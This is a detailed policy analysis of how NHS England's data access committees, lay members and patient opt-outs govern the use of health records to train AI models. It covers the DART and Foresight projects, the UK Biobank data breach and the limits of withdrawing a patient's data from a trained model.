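NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members* listed eleven people in April 2026. Three represented NHS England. The other eight, including the chair, were independent, and two of them were lay members. If all eleven voted and the two lay members agreed, they would need four more votes for a majority.

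The quorum rule for NHS England's Advisory Group for Data requires independent members to attend, but not lay members. A meeting needs five members, including at least three independent members and two from NHS England, and the SIRO's representative must also attend. On 4 June 2026, a week before the DART discussion, six members attended but neither lay adviser did, and the group met anyway, whereas Barts Health would have cancelled the meeting.

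Independent members do not always have a majority on NHS England's Advisory Group for Data. For part of the meeting on 26 June 2025, the group had three independent members and three from NHS England. The Senior Information Risk Owner's representative said that if there were a vote, one NHS England member would stand aside. That arrangement was unavailable on 23 October, when the group had only two independent members for several items, and it went ahead under a clause for "exceptional circumstances". At both meetings, the members suggested counting how often this happened and perhaps publishing the figure in the annual report.

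A lay adviser, Jenny Westaway, chaired the October meeting, so lay members can evidently hold the most influential position in the group. At that meeting, the group declined to support two applications from an arthritis register, partly because it could not establish what role the drug company AstraZeneca would have. It also asked about lay membership on a committee that the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine planned to set up to approve projects under a general permission. This matters because NHS England would be handing over part of its control, and patients might have only the representation the school chose to give them in later decisions.

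### How other committees compare

The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) gives lay members a larger share of the seats. Its *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2025) record several small groups that met that March. Lay members filled three of the four places in one, two of four in another and one of three in another. CAG also makes only recommendations. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications, and the Secretary of State decides on other uses, such as audits.

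CAG's conditions can still delay a project. A team at Oxford wanted to use a registry of bowel cancer patients for audits and service planning, but had no full plan for telling patients about this. The sub-committee with three lay members recommended support on the condition that no confidential information moved until CAG had approved the plan and the materials. Cardiff University wanted the records of 50,000 to 100,000 people referred for genetic testing. CAG asked for plainer patient information, and the researchers rewrote it and tried it out at a branch of the Women's Institute. CAG then noticed that nobody had asked the women about the central issue of using records without consent, and required the team to do so before its first annual review.

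These changes are unusually easy to trace in CAG's minutes, which set out each request next to the applicant's reply. But most of them concern what patients are told about a project rather than what the researchers do with the data.

| Committee | Lay places | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barts Health | 2 of up to 16 | The committee, and approval needs both lay members | Approved requests, but not the discussion |
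| AGD | 2 of 11 | NHS England | Minutes with the group's advice, and dissent if a member asks |
| CAG sub-committees, March 2025 | 1 of 3 to 3 of 4 | Health Research Authority or Secretary of State | Minutes with applicants' replies and the conditions |

Scotland has gone further than England by letting public members share in decisions rather than only contribute to advice. Its health boards delegate authority to the Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care, whose committee includes public members. INSIGHT, a hub for eye scans and related records, is closer to AGD. Patients, members of the public and specialists on its advisory board consider requests, but the NHS organisations that control the data make the final decision.

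### What to ask when the output is a model

A data access committee that treats a request to train a model like a request for statistics will miss several differences between them. A researcher who counts how many lung cancer patients are alive after five years produces a table. A checker can read it in a few minutes and remove any number small enough to identify one person. Training a model produces a file of perhaps millions of numbers, none of which means anything to a reader. Hospitals whose patients were never in the data may then use the model for years.

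The stated purpose has to cover training the model, and the applicant should say what the finished model will do and for whom. AGD looks for this information. When the company Sanius Health applied in 2025 to use records of people with sickle cell disease, the group could not tell whether or how the project would use AI, or what commercial interest Sanius and the drug company Vertex had in it. Staff withdrew the application during the meeting. AGD doesn't normally publish its comments on withdrawn applications, and these are public only because the SIRO's representative requested it.

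Data minimisation is harder to apply to a model, because developers can nearly always argue that more data would help. DART justified its large cohort by saying it would reduce bias in the algorithm, which AGD rightly called an over-simplification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of 100,000 scans come from one ethnic group. Doubling the cohort raises that group's scans from 2,000 to 4,000, which may improve the model's accuracy for them. But the group's share is still 2%, and if doctors have tended to diagnose its members late, the extra scans repeat the same error. AGD asked Oxford to explain how it would deal with bias and to give specific examples of how the data would influence the training.

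A model can also memorise records. Training adjusts the numbers in the model to reduce its errors on the training examples. If one patient has a very unusual combination of illnesses, the easiest way to reduce the error may be to fit that patient almost exactly. Someone who later gets hold of the model can test it with a record they already have. If its prediction is much more confident for that record than for similar ones, the person was probably in the training data. When everyone in the dataset has lung cancer, knowing that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. Models that generate text or images can sometimes reproduce a training example outright.

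Because a model can memorise records it was trained on, it matters whether the model may leave the secure data environment, the controlled system where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. A model that stays inside is of little use to other hospitals, so the developer will want to take it out. Once it is out, deleting the training data does not delete what the model has learned from it. A committee could ask the developer to test for memorisation before export, or could let other hospitals send queries to the model without receiving a copy.

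Commercial use and later reuse are closely linked, because a company might adapt a lung model for another disease or sell it in a country whose patients contributed nothing to it. AGD thought Optellum and GE Healthcare appeared to be determining the purpose of the DART work, which would make them more than contractors. It judged that the application did not meet NHS England's standard on commercial purposes. It asked for more work on who would own the intellectual property, and for evidence of patients' views on that ownership and on the use of AI.

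AGD's advice on DART covered purpose, minimisation and commercial use in detail, and its question about ownership touched on reuse. It did not mention memorised records or whether the trained model could leave. These points may have had to wait because the application was so incomplete that the group also had to ask where Oxford would store the data and who would have access. On the same day, the group told NHS England to check the download controls for two other projects, but that advice concerned data, not models.

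### An impact assessment with a public workshop

In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, set out an algorithmic impact assessment for a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform, which was to give developers access to NHS scans. The developer would first write down the good and bad effects its system might have, and for whom. After an initial check, the developer would present the project at a workshop, where patients and members of the public could ask questions and suggest harms the developer had missed. The developer would then revise the assessment, and the data access committee would use it in deciding on the application. The assessment would then be published, and the developer would update it as the project changed.

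The workshop takes place early enough to make a difference, and the developer has to respond to it in a document that the committee reads. It would also involve more people than the one or two lay members on a committee. But the developer summarises its own critics' views, so the workshop's value depends heavily on whether the committee has an independent record to compare with that summary.

The NHS announced a trial of the assessment when the institute published the design. This shows that the NHS intended to use it, but it remains unproven that any developer gained or lost access to scans because of an assessment. The institute's report could not include such a case because the platform was still only a proposal. Four years later, in its advice on DART, AGD asked for much of what an assessment would have contained, including the effect on bias and the public's view of the companies' role,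 but did not mention one.

### Do lay members have equal power?

McKay and colleagues rated these committees "strong" for influence because lay members have "equal decision-making powers". This is true of AGD only in a narrow sense, because no member has the power to decide. Lay advisers can speak on any item and chair the meeting, so they have the same chance as other members to persuade NHS England.

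Lay members may also have relevant professional experience. NHS England's *Roles and responsibilities of Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members* allows a lay member to contribute experience as a patient, carer or research participant, or knowledge of public engagement and advocacy, so someone could qualify through professional work. Westaway, for example, declared a role with the National Data Guardian. At a meeting of the group in June 2025, Westaway also declared some paid work on training courses for Our Future Health, a large research programme whose application was on the agenda. The other members agreed that neither prevented Westaway from taking part.

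There is a good case for recruiting people like this. The main issues in the DART papers were who legally controlled the data and what an earlier agreement allowed, and a newcomer would struggle to spot the problem in a long meeting with several other applications to discuss. But someone who works in the field may come to see its usual practices as normal. A patient may be surprised that a company would own a model trained on NHS records, which an expert might overlook. With only two seats, AGD can't easily have both kinds of lay member at every meeting, and nobody has shown which kind changes more decisions.

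Staff also limit members' influence by choosing which papers they see, since members cannot object to something they have not seen. At a May 2025 meeting of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (AGD), staff supplied curated papers and asked about a single point. In October 2025 the group noted that it had received "a curated set of documentation" on a Covid-19 research programme and that NHS England wanted answers to four specific points. Supplying selected papers can be a sensible use of members' time. The October item concerned revised versions of proposals from a batch of eight that AGD had reviewed on 12 June, and members did not need the whole file to see whether the revisions had worked.

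The proposals had changed, and AGD agreed that Covid-19 was now central enough to two of them to meet the data sharing agreement's requirement. This is good evidence that the group's advice can alter a project, but much weaker evidence of lay influence, because the published minutes of that item record one observation from the clinical members and none from the lay adviser who chaired.

Members see less of an application once it has been approved. Each month the independent members review a small sample of applications to check whether NHS England dealt with their comments. In June 2026 they reviewed six and found most of the responses clear, but some inadequate or impossible to follow. On an application from Cardiff University, they concluded that staff had given them incorrect information, that this made their advice invalid, and that the request should have come back to them. Another of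 their points on that application seemed to have received no reply. On a different application, they could not tell whether the published summary would explain the role of HeartFlow, a company that makes software for analysing heart scans.

Few advisory bodies check on their own advice, and AGD does so in public. But members spend only about ten minutes on each application, and they examine NHS England's replies rather than the finished research. They do not check whether a model works equally well for the groups they were worried about. They may learn what a developer has done when it comes back for more data, which is how they came to question DART's algorithm, but a company that needs no more data does not have that reason to return.

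### What the UK Biobank breach revealed

Even a well-informed committee depends on the controls that apply after it approves access. In April 2026, UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data and samples from about 500,000 volunteers, discovered that people were offering some of its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Its oversight committee's report on the breach describes three listings that appeared to offer de-identified records of individual participants, including one advertised as covering all 500,000 (UK Biobank, 2026). The charity believes that nobody bought any of the data.

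UK Biobank had approved the projects the data came from. According to the hospitals involved, in two of the three cases the person who took the data was not on the project and had used the login of a colleague who was. UK Biobank could not independently verify this, and the third case remained partly unexplained.

Since 2024 most researchers had been able to use the data only on UK Biobank's online platform. The platform blocked them from downloading the files it supplied but let them export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained individual records. A user could alter a data file, label it as analysis and export it. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed to keep GP records off the platform until it had a system for checking outputs. So they knew about the weakness, but researchers went on using the other data.

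The charity's own monitoring also missed the listings. The charity learned of them from an anonymous researcher, then banned the institutions it had linked to them and closed the platform. It said the platform would reopen only with output checks, done by hand at first, and it planned to have an automated system in early 2027.

Such checks would make this breach much harder to repeat, but a system that looks for rows of participants' data in a results file won't find a record that a model has memorised. The oversight committee recommended new research on a related problem, the risk of re-identification, including the risk from the next generation of AI models.

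The two sides dispute how much harm the breach could do. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, argues in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) that anyone who knows a little about a participant could find the rest of that person's record. UK Biobank accepts that re-identification is possible but knows of no case in 14 years where it happened without the participant's cooperation. That is somewhat reassuring, but UK Biobank missed the sale listings and might also miss a re-identification.

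Participants had little part in the response. Their advisory group met on 27 April, thirteen days after the tip-off and four days after a minister told Parliament. It helped with the messages to other participants. The five-person oversight committee interviewed two participants, whom UK Biobank's head of participant engagement had identified. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those the charity could contact. The others may have been content to stay, or may not have thought leaving would help.

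The breach has also affected policy on NHS data. The Data Strategy Advisory Panel (2026) advises the health department and had two patient and public members at its May meeting. At that meeting, panel members called for an enforceable definition of a secure data environment, centred on output checking. Officials were already working on a definition and also proposed an audit of data holdings, which panel members suggested extending to older data held by university hospitals and research teams.

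### AGD after NHS England

The government is merging NHS England into the Department of Health and Social Care. Fistein wrote in June 2026 that responsibility for data was expected to move to the department and that AGD would keep working through the transition. Fistein did not say what form the group would take afterwards, or whether it would keep two lay seats.

This would be the second such transfer in a few years. NHS England took over the national datasets from NHS Digital in 2023, and the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care issued the guidance on AGD at the time to preserve the existing safeguards. That guidance is addressed to NHS England, and it is the basis for AGD's independent majority, lay members and published minutes. If the department takes over the data, someone will have to apply the same expectations to the department, which is run by the minister who would normally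 write them.

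## Why did the NHS pause an AI model that public contributors had helped approve?

AGD can advise only on requests it receives. In May 2025 researchers announced that they were training an AI model called Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. AGD had never reviewed the project, which a research consortium had approved with the help of public contributors. NHS England paused the work about three weeks after the announcement because doctors' representatives objected that they had not known it used GP records.

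### What Foresight predicts

Foresight estimates what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers turn each person's coded record into a list of events in date order, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations and hospital admissions. During training, the model receives the beginning of a list and assigns a probability to each possible next event. The training software then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the event that actually came next. To look further ahead, researchers can add a predicted event to the list and run the model again.

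Suppose a patient's list includes type 2 diabetes, a stroke and a recent chest infection. To use invented numbers, the model might give a 12% probability that the next event is a hospital admission, compared with 3% for someone of the same age without those illnesses. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares this to auto-complete and names clinicians, planners and policymakers as the people it could help. A planner might use the estimates to predict demand for beds, while a clinician might use them to choose patients for early treatment, where a mistake would matter more to the individual patient.

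*Foresight* (2022) describes training and testing an earlier version of the model on free text from King's College Hospital in London going back to 1999, notes on people with serious mental illness at the South London and Maudsley NHS trust, and records from an American hospital's critical care units. Researchers at University College London and King's College London developed the national version, which used coded data. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the national version used Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta.

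NHS England says the national dataset contains more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dating from November 2018 to December 2023. The team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list about 8 billion events from eight datasets. These totals work out to roughly 140 to 175 events per person.

The argument for using everyone's records is strongest for rare conditions. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would affect about 570 people in England, but only 13 or so of the 1.3 million in South London and Maudsley's area. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the researchers' announcement from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, makes the same argument for minority groups, whom research often leaves out. More records help when numbers are small, but AGD's caution about bias in the DART application also applies here.

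### A dataset for Covid-19 only

The GP records came from a collection that the NHS set up in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator, the campaign group medConfidential describes the collection as the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out of sharing it. The June 2025 minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data describe the collection as for Covid-19 purposes only.

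It is debatable whether Foresight met that restriction. The project's official title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the records start before the pandemic and end after the emergency. A model of that period could help researchers study how delayed care in 2020 affected people's later health, for example. But the announcement gave hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict, and none of these is specific to Covid-19. Almost any study of English patients between 2018 and 2023 could be presented as a study of health across the pandemic, so the restriction would rule out very little if this title were enough to meet it.

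The researchers acknowledged the restriction in their announcement, describing the model's scope as "currently restricted to Covid-related research" and saying they were exploring how to expand it. According to their slides, the model and its predictions also had to stay inside NHS England's secure data environment, under the same data sharing agreement. The researchers were treating the restriction as a limit on how people use the finished model, whereas the GP bodies treated it as a limit on what researchers could train. The difference matters because a model trained on full medical histories can predict far more than the effects of Covid-19, whatever its permitted uses.

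NHS England was more open about a similar change elsewhere. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that in May 2025 NHS England wrote to GP practices about expanding OpenSAFELY, the platform that the Greater Manchester juries had favoured, to research on other subjects. GPs therefore knew about the expansion, even if they disagreed with it.

### How the consortium approved its own projects

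*Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's answer to a written question in the House of Lords on 30 June 2025, gives the fullest official account of the approval route. The route began with a 2020 agreement between NHS Digital, which then held the national datasets, and a consortium of universities studying Covid-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charitable company Health Data Research UK, leads the consortium's research programme.

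The agreement let the universities approve projects themselves, as long as the consortium's oversight committee also approved each one. A representative of NHS Digital, and later of NHS England, sat on the committee. The committee had to keep a list of projects and send the NHS a report every quarter.

AGD's predecessor, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD), reviewed the agreement at least eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. The Professional Advisory Group, which represents GPs' interests in the pandemic data, advised on it in 2020 and 2021. But neither IGARD nor AGD reviewed individual projects. According to medConfidential, work on the national version of Foresight started in 2023, after these reviews. NHS England told AGD about an amendment to the agreement in February 2024, but medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the minutes from that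 time.

Merron listed 71 projects that had taken this route, of which 61 were live, nine had finished and one, Foresight, was on hold. medConfidential refers to more than 100. The numbers assigned to projects run past 100 but skip some, so proposals that never went ahead may explain some of the difference.

The arrangement was reasonable in 2020, when researchers urgently needed to know how Covid-19 affected people with heart disease, and medConfidential accepts that projects then deserved the benefit of the doubt. It was also quick, taking an average of one month from proposal to decision, according to the consortium's working rules, which medConfidential quotes. Many of the projects asked conventional questions, such as how vaccination affected the risk of blood clots, and examining each in full would have been a poor use of AGD's time.

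medConfidential points to minutes from 15 May 2025 in which NHS England confirmed that Foresight was "novel", one of the grounds for sending a request to AGD. By that standard, AGD should have considered the project before training began. Instead, it received an update eight days after the public announcement.

### The objection and the pause

NIHR Maudsley Biomedical Research Centre (2025) published the announcement on 7 May. Later that month the Joint GP IT Committee, which brings together the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), wrote to NHS England. HSJ's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* (2025) reported that the committee was "very surprised and extremely concerned", questioned whether the project was lawful, and criticised an "apparent absence of strict governance arrangements".

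The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). NHS England paused it on 29 May and asked its own data protection officer to conduct a review. Its public statement, in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), did not mention a referral to the ICO.

NHS England also said, correctly, that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. But that review took place years earlier and did not answer the committee's complaint that nobody had told it about this particular use of the data. The BMA and the RCGP also have members on the advisory group, so they had a say on the agreement but learned about Foresight after the training had begun.

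### AGD's review of eight other projects

NHS England had already told the consortium that it could not start any new projects under the agreement, according to the 5 June minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (AGD). A final batch of eight projects, which did not include Foresight, was still under consideration, and on 12 June NHS England asked AGD whether each should proceed.

| Project | View of most members | Main point |
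|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer in people with severe mental illness | Supported | Covid-19 arguably a secondary aim, but within scope |
| Dental visits to A&E | Not supported (two in favour) | Covid-19 not central enough |
| Care of people with atrial fibrillation | Supported | Could inform national policy |
| Stroke and dementia | Supported | Should focus on Covid-19, and any commercial use might breach the agreement |
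| Statins and anticoagulants after a stroke | Not supported (two in favour, if the applicant justified the link to Covid-19) | Covid-19 not central enough |
| Simulation of aortic disease | Not supported (two in favour) | Covid-19 an addition to a wider project |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | Supported | References to future research should go |
| Unplanned hospital use in the last year of life | Not supported (four against, one unsure) | Purpose too broad |

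The group therefore supported four projects, and most of its members did not support the other four. medConfidential was wrong to say in its complaint that a majority failed. It also said that Health Data Research UK had already approved all eight, and concluded that its process fell short of NHS England's standards. But according to the minutes from 5 June, the consortium was still reviewing the projects. It might have rejected or changed some of them itself.

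Even so, half the batch had problems with the same restriction, which suggests that researchers had come to interpret it loosely. The papers for all eight were also unclear about which datasets would be used. The two revised proposals satisfied AGD in October, so project-level checks can lead to changes as well as refusals.

It is hard to say whether AGD would have supported Foresight. It supported the stroke and dementia project even though that project aimed partly to improve models that predict risk. But Foresight could predict almost any kind of medical event, so it looks more like the aortic disease project, where Covid-19 was only part of a wider purpose. Members might have supported a version that made predictions about the pandemic's effects.

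AGD also asked whether any of the eight would use AI, and advised the universities to find out how people would use the resulting models after the projects ended. One of its two lay advisers attended. The minutes record how many members took each view but not which ones, so outsiders can't tell what difference the lay adviser made.

### Security, purpose and opt-outs

The researchers and NHS England defended Foresight mainly on security. Only approved researchers could use the data, and only inside NHS England's secure data environment. Results could leave only after NHS staff had checked that they would not identify anyone. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power, but neither could see the records, the model or its results. medConfidential, the project's harshest critic, accepts that the model stayed in what it calls a "locked folder".

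These controls make theft or misuse of the data less likely, but they do not affect whether the researchers had permission to use it for this purpose. Permission was the concern of the RCGP (2025), which wanted to be sure that researchers were not using records "beyond its scope". The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, also argued that nobody should use patients' data beyond what they had given permission for. That describes the problem less exactly, because the pandemic collection included everyone who had not opted out, without asking their permission.

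The two sides also disagreed about whether the data was anonymous. The announcement described records from which "personal information has been stripped away", and the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the data anonymised. Names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers had been removed, and a code replaced each patient's identity. But medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of her maternity care remain in the data and are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them and had access to the records could find the rest of her history. Under the ICO's guidance, data of this kind is personal data, so data protection law still applies.

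medConfidential also complained that the team had not assessed how it would prove that the model, a file of several gigabytes, contained no patient data. This objection has less force while the model stays where it is. But NHS England's plans for Foresight include testing it in other nations, which would probably require somebody to move the model or give people elsewhere access to it.

The opt-outs gave patients only partial control. The pandemic GP collection excluded people who had opted out through their GP practice. People who had registered only the National Data Opt-out, which covers uses of confidential information beyond a person's own care, were still included because NHS England used a pandemic exemption to set that opt-out aside for this data. medConfidential regards the exemption as legitimate for pandemic work, but that reason for ignoring people's choices disappears if Foresight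 was not pandemic work.

Patients also could not easily find out about the project. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre had a web page on it, but NHS England's register of data uses covered only the overall agreement. A patient who checked the register would have found a line about research on Covid-19 and heart disease, and would have needed to know that a separate organisation published the list of projects. medConfidential argues that this broke the "no surprises" rule, one of the Caldicott principles for how the NHS uses confidential patient information.

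The critics have a strong case on transparency. Lawfulness is less clear, because it depends on how a regulator or court would read the Covid-19 restriction and on agreements that reviewers had examined several times. medConfidential goes further and accuses Health Data Research UK of deceiving both the public and NHS England. Its complaint does not establish this, and the group concedes that it does not know when or how the decisions were made, or what the decision-makers were told. An NHS representative also sat on the oversight committee, which makes it harder to blame the consortium alone.

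### The complaints and the August 2026 preprint

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on 6 July 2025, asking whether the project had broken data protection law. It also argued that NHS England's internal review was too narrow and would not examine NHS England's own policies.

The ICO and NHS England evidently corresponded about Foresight. In September 2025 the ICO withheld part of the information from someone who had asked to see the letters, according to its disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). No ICO finding was public by late 2026.

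In August 2026 the research team posted a preprint (a draft paper) about the model. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the secure data environment because the team had not asked NHS staff to check any results for release before the pause. medConfidential therefore asks what the claims in the 2025 announcement were based on.

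Because no results had been published, two cabinet ministers praised Foresight before anyone outside the team could check how well it worked. The announcement did mostly describe what the model "could" do, and it presented the model as a pilot still in training. The researchers might also have seen encouraging results that they could not take out of the secure data environment. The lack of published results does not mean that Foresight fails to predict illness.

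The project still appears to be on hold. NHS England's case study, last edited in July 2025, carries a notice that the research is paused. After the preprint came out, medConfidential wrote that nobody had submitted the project for approval. MedConfidential also believes the internal investigation's report is not public. Without it, patients cannot see whether NHS England thinks the project broke a rule, or what the team would have to change before restarting.

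### What were the public contributors asked to judge?

The announcement says members of the public "continue to contribute to approving and shaping the research". A longer version of the press release, which medConfidential quotes, includes a comment from a public contributor "involved in reviewing and approving this project". These descriptions suggest that contributors had a say in approving the project as well as in the wording of leaflets. But neither the announcement nor NHS England's case study states how many contributors there were, which papers they read, or whether they could have refused approval. Merron's answer mentions the NHS representative on the oversight committee but no public members.

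The consortium's rules required a plain English summary of each project. From the summary alone, a contributor could judge whether predicting illness was a worthwhile aim and whether it was right to include everyone. It would help much less in judging whether GP records collected for the pandemic could be used to train a general model, because that depended on the data sharing agreement and the terms under which practices had handed over their records. AGD's specialists know how to read such documents, and the GPs' representatives had a direct interest in one of them.

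The main fault therefore seems to be in how the project was approved. The consortium's committee did work that would normally involve several bodies, and it had an interest in seeing its own research go ahead. Public contributors could contribute to that committee, but they could not replace an independent group or the profession responsible for the records. Adding more contributors would not have solved this unless someone had also told them that AGD and the GPs had not seen the project.

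The panel may still bear some responsibility, because contributors didn't need legal training to ask whether patients would be surprised to learn that their GP records had trained an AI model, or whether their GPs knew. No published record shows what the contributors said, so we can't tell whether they missed the problem, raised it and were reassured by the researchers, or raised it and were ignored.

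NHS England's case study nonetheless states that public involvement "ensures alignment with public expectations". A few contributors can tell researchers what troubles them, but they cannot establish what 57 million people expect, particularly when most have never heard of the project. The Foresight team also hopes to add clinicians' notes to the model, the kind of data that worried the earlier jury on free text.

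GPs, who are legally responsible for their patients' records, got the project paused through their representatives about three weeks after it was announced. They may lose this influence, because medConfidential reports that the health secretary wants to transfer decisions about access to GP data from the profession to ministers.

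## Do record access and opt-outs give patients a say over AI?

Patients have less power over their own records than the GPs who got Foresight paused. Patients have four separate powers, which people often confuse: reading the record, seeing who has opened it, seeing which projects have used it, and stopping its use.

| Power | How it works in England | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | The NHS App shows many patients much of their GP record | Helps patients find errors |
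| Seeing who opened it | Patients can ask the organisation, but the app has no full log | Exposes snooping by staff, but probably not bulk copying for research |
| Seeing which projects used it | Public registers list projects, not the patients in them | Shows what the NHS has approved |
| Stopping its use | Two separate opt-outs cover different data | Keeps some records out of some future training sets |

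### How often patients find errors

In the United States, the OpenNotes movement encourages health services to let patients read their clinicians' notes. It began in 2010 with a trial of 20,000 patients, and by 2020 more than 44 million people could read their notes. England has moved more slowly. Understanding Patient Data's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing for Parliament from an initiative that explains how the NHS uses records, describes a plan to show patients new GP entries automatically. The plan stalled in 2022 over concerns about patient safety, safeguarding and the work of checking records in advance.

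The main evidence on errors comes from three American health systems that had shared notes for up to seven years. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year. About 21% thought they had found a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious, which is roughly one in eleven of all the patients surveyed.

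The mistakes that patients considered very serious most often concerned diagnoses (27.5%) and medical history (23.9%). In 6.5% of cases the notes were about somebody else. One patient's doctor had read only a summary, which listed two cancerous lymph nodes. The patient noticed that the full report listed three, which changes the stage of the cancer and the treatment options.

Patients reported these errors themselves, and some may have been wrong. Only 22% of the people invited replied, and those who had found a mistake may have been more willing to reply. But studies elsewhere have also found that errors are common. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 users of a British patient portal (18%) had noticed one. In the Swedish survey *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, half of the mental health patients had noticed an error.

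In the Swedish survey, about 42% of patients who found an error or omission took no action. Sweden once had a comment box that could have helped, which let patients comment on a particular note. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, analysed 1,655 comments from Uppsala, the only region where patients could share them with staff. More than a third were about inaccuracies. One patient pointed out that a note named the right foot when the problem was with the left.

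Staff had no duty to read the comments, because lawyers had decided that the comments were not public information. The function ended in late 2021, when the technology behind it became obsolete, and nobody has brought it back. Only 659 people in a region of about 400,000 had used it to contact staff, but users had to switch it on again at every login.

### Do corrections reach the training data?

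Neither Bell and colleagues nor Hagström and colleagues set out to track corrections into research datasets, so it is unclear how often corrections reach them. A correction could get lost if a clinician doesn't accept it and change the record, or if other organisations already hold copies of the mistake. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, patients in focus groups described wrong information following them from one service to another.

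How a record is corrected also affects whether the correction reaches a model. Suppose a GP has wrongly entered a code for diabetes and corrects it with a written note, leaving the code in place. A model trained only on codes, as the national version of Foresight was, would still be trained on the wrong diagnosis. Even if the GP removes the code, a dataset that researchers extracted last year will still contain it unless they take a new extract. A model already trained on the old extract will not change until somebody retrains it.

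Uneven correction could also introduce bias. In the American survey, patients with a master's degree or doctorate were 38% more likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree, while those with no education beyond high school were 43% less likely. People who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report one than English speakers. Their notes probably did not contain so many fewer mistakes. If clinicians mostly correct the errors that patients report, the records of less educated patients may stay less accurate, and a model trained on them may work less well for those patients.

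Reading a record can therefore improve the data for AI, but it gives the patient no say in whether a developer uses that data.

### Who has looked, and for which project?

An access log lists who has opened a record and when. The BMA (2026) wants the NHS App to show patients a full log, with the reason for each access, and says it will remain concerned about the government's plans for shared records until the app does. Unauthorised access is a good reason to want such a log. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts more than 300 reports of it from health organisations between January and mid-October. The ICO has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff for such offences in the past decade.

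Hospitals keep their own access logs, and some have software that flags suspicious activity. But the National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) reports that organisations do not always have enough staff to investigate the alerts, and that some cases are discovered only when a patient or colleague raises a concern. Patients who could see the log might recognise a name that the software would not flag, such as that of a former partner who works at the hospital.

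An access log would be much less useful for finding out about AI. Researchers usually copy records in bulk and work on them in a separate system, so they may never open an individual patient's file in the hospital's own software. The log could therefore be empty even if the patient's records were used to train a model.

Registers of data uses partly fill this gap. They name the organisations that have received data and give the purpose, but patients have to work out whether a dataset of, for example, people with heart disease in England includes them. A register can also lack detail, as NHS England's did in the case of Foresight. medConfidential wants the NHS App to show patients every project. That would be an improvement if patients saw each project before work began, because they could then opt out in time.

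### What the English opt-outs cover

Patients in England have two opt-outs. The GP opt-out, also called the Type 1 opt-out, stops a practice from sharing information in a patient's GP record for purposes other than that patient's own care. The National Data Opt-out applies to the use of confidential patient information from any part of the health service for research or planning. The NHS introduced it in its present form in 2018. Patients can register the national opt-out online, but for the GP opt-out they must send a form to their practice.

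Neither of the English opt-outs affects direct care. A patient who has registered both can still have a scan read by an AI tool, because the hospital is using the tool to treat that patient. The Australian and Irish juries wanted people to be able to decline AI in their care, which the opt-outs do not allow.

The national opt-out also does not cover anonymised data. It applies to "confidential" information, which identifies a patient and describes their health or care. The NHS no longer treats data as confidential once an organisation has removed enough identifying detail, so a hospital could train a model on anonymised scans from patients who have opted out.

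Datasets like Foresight's, in which a code replaces each patient's identity, are difficult cases. Data protection law still applies to them, but the opt-out may not, because it depends on whether the information is confidential, which is a different legal test. Patients who have chosen to keep their records out of research may reasonably be surprised by this.

The effect of an opt-out also depends on when an organisation applies it. NHS staff can exclude patients who have opted out if they check the opt-out list before removing identifiers from the data. The GP opt-out applies earlier, because it keeps the record from leaving the practice. But exemptions can override a patient's choice, as one did for the data used for Foresight.

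### Can a patient withdraw from a trained model?

Opting out after training is much less effective. Training combines small adjustments from every record into one set of numbers, so the model has no separate part for each patient that the developer could delete. The only sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing time, and a developer who did it for every withdrawal might never finish.

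A developer can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions. Only one of the models then has to be retrained, although the combined system may be less accurate. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the withdrawn record. Their success is hard to prove, and they do not change copies that other hospitals already hold.

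medConfidential, which doubts that anyone can check a very large model for patient data, would keep the model inside the secure environment and release only findings that people can read and challenge, such as which patients benefit most from a drug. This would make withdrawal easier to manage, but it would rule out many products, including software that reads each new patient's scan at another hospital.

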